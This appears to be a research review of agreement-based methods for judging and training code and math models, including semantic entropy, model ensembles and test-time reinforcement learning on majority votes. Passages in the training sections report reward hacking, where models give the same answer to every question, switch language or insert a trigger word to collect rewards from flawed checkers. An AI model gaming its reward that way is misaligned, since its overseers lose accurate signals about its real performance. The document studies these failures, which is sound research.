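Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on 426 MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks. For each task they sampled ten programs and generated 1,000 inputs. These are averages over the models:

| Measure | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Incoherence | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Tasks with errors that showed some disagreement | 69% | 66% |
| Error rate on tasks with no observed disagreement | 0.19 | 0.05 |

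The bound holds but is very loose. On MBPP, incoherence of 0.12 guarantees an error rate of at least 0.06, a fifth of the actual rate. On tasks where the researchers saw no disagreement, a randomly chosen program still gave the wrong output 19% of the time.

The method for estimating incoherence is part of the problem. For each input, it compares two programs drawn at random, sometimes the same program twice, rather than all ten. Suppose nine programs behave identically and the tenth differs from them on 1% of inputs. The draw pairs the tenth program with one of the others 18% of the time, so the chance that a given input exposes the difference is 0.18 × 0.01. A test of 1,000 inputs would therefore miss it about 17% of the time. Running all ten programs on the same 1,000 inputs would almost certainly find it.

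In another experiment with GPT-4o, the number of programs mattered more than the number of inputs. On MBPP, comparing two programs detected 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72% and 50 detected 81%. Generation for the whole benchmark cost $9 with ten programs and $44 with 50. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%, since more varied samples disagree more often.

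Incoherence was better for comparing models than for estimating how often each one fails. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with any error (rank correlations were 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval). For individual tasks, the average correlation between incoherence and error was 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Researchers could therefore use incoherence to compare models on new tasks without writing reference solutions, but they couldn't use it to identify which unanimous programs are wrong.

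### Adding a second model

In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs sampled from a single model agree on a wrong answer. They sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and clustered them using the benchmark's private tests. Among problems with at least three wrong programs, five or six programs fell into the same wrong cluster 31% of the time for GLM4-9B and 49% of the time for Qwen3-8B. When they instead took three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

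A cluster of five in the mixed set must contain at least two programs from each model, so the drop shows that the two models rarely made the same mistake. The private tests also make it less likely that the large single-model clusters came from missed edge cases.

The confidence measure *ensemble semantic entropy* averages the cluster shares of several models and takes the entropy of the result. This equals the average of the models' separate entropies plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their distributions differ. If one model always produces bug X and another always produces bug Y, each has an entropy of zero, but the ensemble's entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both always produce X, the ensemble's entropy is also zero.

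The researchers compared this measure with ordinary semantic entropy on LiveCodeBench, using 12 programs per problem and inputs written by a third model or by one of the models under test. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation between entropy and the share of tests passed from −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM4-9B alone already had a correlation of −0.74. Combining the two largest models gave −0.66, no better than gpt-oss-120B alone. Adding a second model clearly helps some models, but these results don't show that an ensemble beats its better member.

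The choice of equivalence check also mattered. Clustering by output gave stronger correlations than entailment, embeddings, text similarity or symbolic execution with CrossHair.

### When too many answers have full confidence

Abstention depends on ranking tasks by confidence, and it works poorly when many tasks tie at the top. Wei and colleagues measured how many correct programs a system could accept while also accepting no more than 5% or 10% of the wrong ones:

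| Model | Measure | Correct programs accepted at 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic entropy | 40% | 62% |
| | Ensemble | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Semantic entropy | 18% | 36% |
| | Ensemble | 49% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Semantic entropy | 41% | 81% |
| | Ensemble | 60% | 87% |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B, ordinary semantic entropy accepts almost exactly twice as many correct programs at a 10% false-positive rate as at 5%. This would happen if more than 10% of the wrong programs had an entropy of zero. Even the strictest threshold would then accept all of them, so reaching either rate would require choosing at random among the tied tasks. The reported figures probably come from linear interpolation across this tie. The ensemble figures don't double in this way, which suggests that the second model separated some of the ties.

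The version of semantic entropy designed for ordinary language, which relies on entailment, did no better than choosing at random. A system using it that accepted 5% of the wrong programs also accepted only about 5% of the correct ones. The entailment model had probably put nearly all the programs in one cluster, as it did in *Functional Entropy*.

In the ensemble comparison, adding a second model changes both the programs being voted on and the confidence score, so the two rows for each model do not rank the same answers. Scoring a fixed set of returned programs both ways would show how much of the gain comes from better confidence scores.

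A system can pass a task to a stronger model instead of declining it. Wei and colleagues sampled five programs each from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B and let the models revise them using the problem's public tests. If enough programs passed those tests and the passing programs agreed closely enough, the system returned one from the largest cluster. Otherwise it drew 15 samples from the larger Qwen3-Coder-485B. The system solved 86.1% of the problems using about 35% of the computation needed by a method that always used the larger model, which solved 87.7%.

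## Using agreement as a training reward

Agreement can also change the model itself. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for responses that match a known correct answer. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, uses the consensus answer instead. A model can therefore train on questions that nobody has answered, including the ones in its own test:

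1. Draw 64 responses to a question and extract their answers.
2. Take the consensus answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely, then repeat with new samples.

For the last step, Zuo and colleagues mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

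$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every response matches the label, all the rewards are equal and the question has no effect.

### What false splits and false merges teach

Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct, eight written as a fraction and four as a decimal, and the other four give four different wrong answers. A check that compares values rewards all 12 correct responses. String matching makes the fraction the label and rewards only the eight that use it. Those eight have $A_i = 1$ and every other response has $A_i = -1$, so training discourages the four correct decimals as strongly as the wrong answers. If the correct responses were instead split evenly among four notations, and the four wrong responses all gave the same string, that wrong answer would become the label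 and none of the 12 correct responses would be rewarded.

A model can avoid false splits by always using the same notation, which raises agreement even if the model is no better at mathematics. Models trained on known answers do adapt to checkers in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite one that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Lost rewards also hurt a model's final performance, and in *TinyV*, restoring them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

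False merges reward different answers as if they were the same. If a numerical tolerance groups 12,000 with 12,001, both get the reward, although at most one is right. If the tests for a program miss a rare bug, programs with the bug get the same reward as correct ones, so training does nothing to remove the bug.

False merges are probably the more dangerous error. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-generation experiment that compared two mixes of random errors that weakened the reward signal equally. The final score was 16.0 when most errors denied rewards to correct programs, 14.6 when most rewarded incorrect ones, and 20.8 when rewards were correct. The damage can be much greater if the model learns to trigger the error. When a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. But in another experiment, weak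 unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points and barely affected accuracy on new problems.

### The lucky-hit effect

TTRL can give many correct rewards even when its label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 5, but the most common answer among ten samples is 7:

| Samples | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers denied a reward | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 three times, 5 once, six other wrong answers | 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
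| 7 six times, 5 once, three other wrong answers | 6 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 nine times, 5 once | 9 | 1 | 0 of 10 |

The scattered wrong answers don't match 7, so they correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is $1 - A - p_c$, where $A$ is agreement and $p_c$ is the share of correct samples. Lucky hits therefore become less common as more of the wrong answers agree.

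When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 contest, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of the base model's predictions. If all the reward errors came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, about 13% of the rewards on those questions were wrong.

The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the model was right on only 12.9% of its attempts before training. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When a question has a wrong label, training encourages only the wrong answer that matches it and discourages all other answers, including the correct one. Lucky hits limit the damage, but the model still needs enough correct labels on other questions to improve.

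### Gains in mathematics

Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, repeated TTRL with symbolic comparison of answers, whereas the pseudocode from Zuo and colleagues counts exact matches between extracted answers. The two studies found similar single-sample accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Benchmark | Zuo and colleagues: before and after | Mehrish and Vascon: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 6.7% → 41.1% |
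| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 39.9% → 67.5% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 47.9% → 85.0% |
| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 23.5% → 21.2% |

False splits would matter most on MATH-500, where many answers are expressions. The final scores there differ by only 1.6 points, so false splits probably had little effect, although the training runs may have differed in other ways. Mehrish and Vascon found an average gain of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

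Training on agreement can improve accuracy more than voting alone. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its voting accuracy before training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels becoming more accurate as the model improves.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with agreement. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Llama's TTRL gain on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%, is therefore better evidence that the method works.

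The decline on GPQA fits the lucky-hit explanation, because mistakes can't scatter widely over three wrong options. But Llama and several other models improved on GPQA, so having few options doesn't always prevent learning.

### Collapse onto one answer

TTRL rewards the most common answer, which makes it more common in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. Drawing more samples for each vote doesn't prevent this, because it reduces only sampling error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, propose weaker updates when the vote is fragmented, but they acknowledge that a large majority for a wrong answer can look reliable.

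A model can also learn to earn the reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions and earning the full reward. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Even a check that correctly identified equivalent answers would reward this wrong consensus, because the answers do match.

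*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) likewise found that the reward jumped just as accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. In a run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Because agreement and the reward both improve during such a collapse, detecting it requires some questions with known answers.

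Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, supplement the vote with evidence from running code. A language model turns each response's working into a short Python program, and responses whose answers match the program's output get extra votes. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training from 15.8% to 20.8%. The method should catch arithmetic mistakes better than misunderstandings, because a program based on flawed reasoning may repeat the flaw.

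### Training on agreement between programs

For programs, the reward needs a different equivalence check. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) rewards programs for textual and structural similarity to a consensus program, so a correct program that uses another algorithm may score poorly. Launer and colleagues instead used Functional Majority Voting (FMV), which selects the program whose outputs best match those of the other samples. During training, a program received a reward of 1 if its outputs matched the consensus on every input, and 0 otherwise.

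They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench. "Best of 64" is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 samples is correct:

| Model | Single sample | Program chosen by FMV | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
| After training, 128 samples per problem | 36.9% | 40.5% | 45.0% |

After training, the model was more accurate on single samples but solved fewer problems within 64 attempts. The percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 131 problems, in which case it would have solved five fewer. Most of the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but best-of-64 accuracy fell in all four versions of the experiment, to between 44.2% and 46.6%. In a separate test, training on half of the problems raised single-sample accuracy on the other half from 31.6% to 34.3%.

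Launer and colleagues conclude that training mainly gave single samples the benefit of voting. They argue that the model didn't improve further because the lucky-hit effect broke down, since its wrong programs often agreed with each other and many were therefore rewarded. This is plausible, but they don't report how many rewards were wrong.

The experiment only partly separates spurious agreement from wrong consensus. As in the selection experiment, the voting and grading inputs were the same, so a failing program could never earn a reward by matching a correct one. Any failing programs rewarded together gave the same wrong outputs on those inputs. But they might differ on other valid inputs, which would make some of their agreement spurious. Repeating the training with model-written inputs would show how much more harm weaker tests cause.

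### Penalising disagreement instead

Training can reduce best-of-64 accuracy even when the rewards don't come from agreement, because it makes samples less varied. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* provides a useful comparison, using Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | Single sample | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 37.3% |
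| Reward for passing public tests with correct outputs | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Reward for agreement | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| Penalty for low agreement only (ERPO) | 36.2% | 49.6% |

The agreement reward tested here was the Probe Consensus Reward, and the model wrote most of its inputs. Training on this reward lowered the score at 64 samples by 6.5 points, while training on correct but incomplete tests lowered it by 1.2. Loss of variety alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the larger decline.

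Low agreement predicted failure much more reliably than high agreement predicted success. Programs that matched the most common output on at most half of the inputs failed the hidden tests 92.0% of the time. Those that matched on every input still failed 44.2% of the time, or 51.9% with the larger Qwen3-8B. The paper doesn't separate failures caused by shared bugs from those caused by inputs that didn't expose a difference between programs.

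ERPO ignores the half of the programs with the highest scores and makes the others less likely, so it never rewards high agreement. It also limits how random the model's output can become. That limit seems to matter, because a similar penalty without it raised best-of-64 accuracy to 43.3% but left single-sample accuracy at 25.0%.

### UCoder

*UCoder* trains a model on agreement without existing problems or tests. The model writes programming problems, about 100 tests for each, and many candidate programs. The method removes programs that often fail to run, clusters the rest by which tests they pass, and picks one program from the largest cluster. It then trains the model to reproduce the chosen programs and repeats the process with the improved model.

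Lucky hits can't help here because the method trains the model only on the program it chooses. If that program is wrong, the model learns to copy a wrong example, and leaving out the other, scattered mistakes doesn't help it.

The paper's convergence theorem assumes that two incorrect programs give the same output on a test with probability at most $p < 1$. For $n$ programs and $m$ tests, it bounds the risk of a wrong match by $n^2p^m$, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Two programs with the same bug break this assumption because they match on every test. Pass/fail signatures make matches even more likely because they record only whether a program passed each test.

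The results for the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that the paper selected are mixed:

| Model | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after six rounds | 72.0% → 85.2% | 13.0% → 22.9% | 34.6% → 41.1% |
| 14B, after five | 75.9% → 86.5% | 22.1% → 20.6% | 43.2% → 40.9% |
| 32B, after four | 86.2% → 89.7% | 22.1% → 21.4% | 44.6% → 45.7% |

All three models improved on the basic Python tasks in MBPP, but only the smallest improved on LiveCodeBench. Progress was uneven between rounds. The 7B model's reported results for rounds two and four are identical on all ten measures, which suggests a copying error. The experiment doesn't show whether the larger models' declines came from false merges, wrong consensus or the narrow range of problems they wrote for themselves.

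### Training confidence on agreement

Agreement can also serve as a target for a model's stated confidence. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, train a model to adjust its stated confidence without using correct answers. Their usual target is a version of P(True) that compares the model's own answer with several alternatives, and each update moves the stated confidence part of the way towards it.

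On 2,000 questions, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.170 to 0.050. When the researchers instead used self-consistency over ten samples as the target and changed nothing else, ECE rose to 0.432. They explain that self-consistency was systematically overconfident and the model learned to copy that overconfidence.

The equivalence check is unlikely to be the main cause. Three of the four datasets were multiple choice, which makes answers easy to compare, and the fourth, GSM8K, has numeric answers. TruthfulQA, one of the multiple-choice sets, is designed around common misconceptions, so the samples may often have agreed on a wrong answer. The experiment covers only one small model, and the researchers had tuned the scaling of P(True) for it in preliminary runs. Using questions with known answers to rescale the agreement scores before training might have avoided some of the damage.
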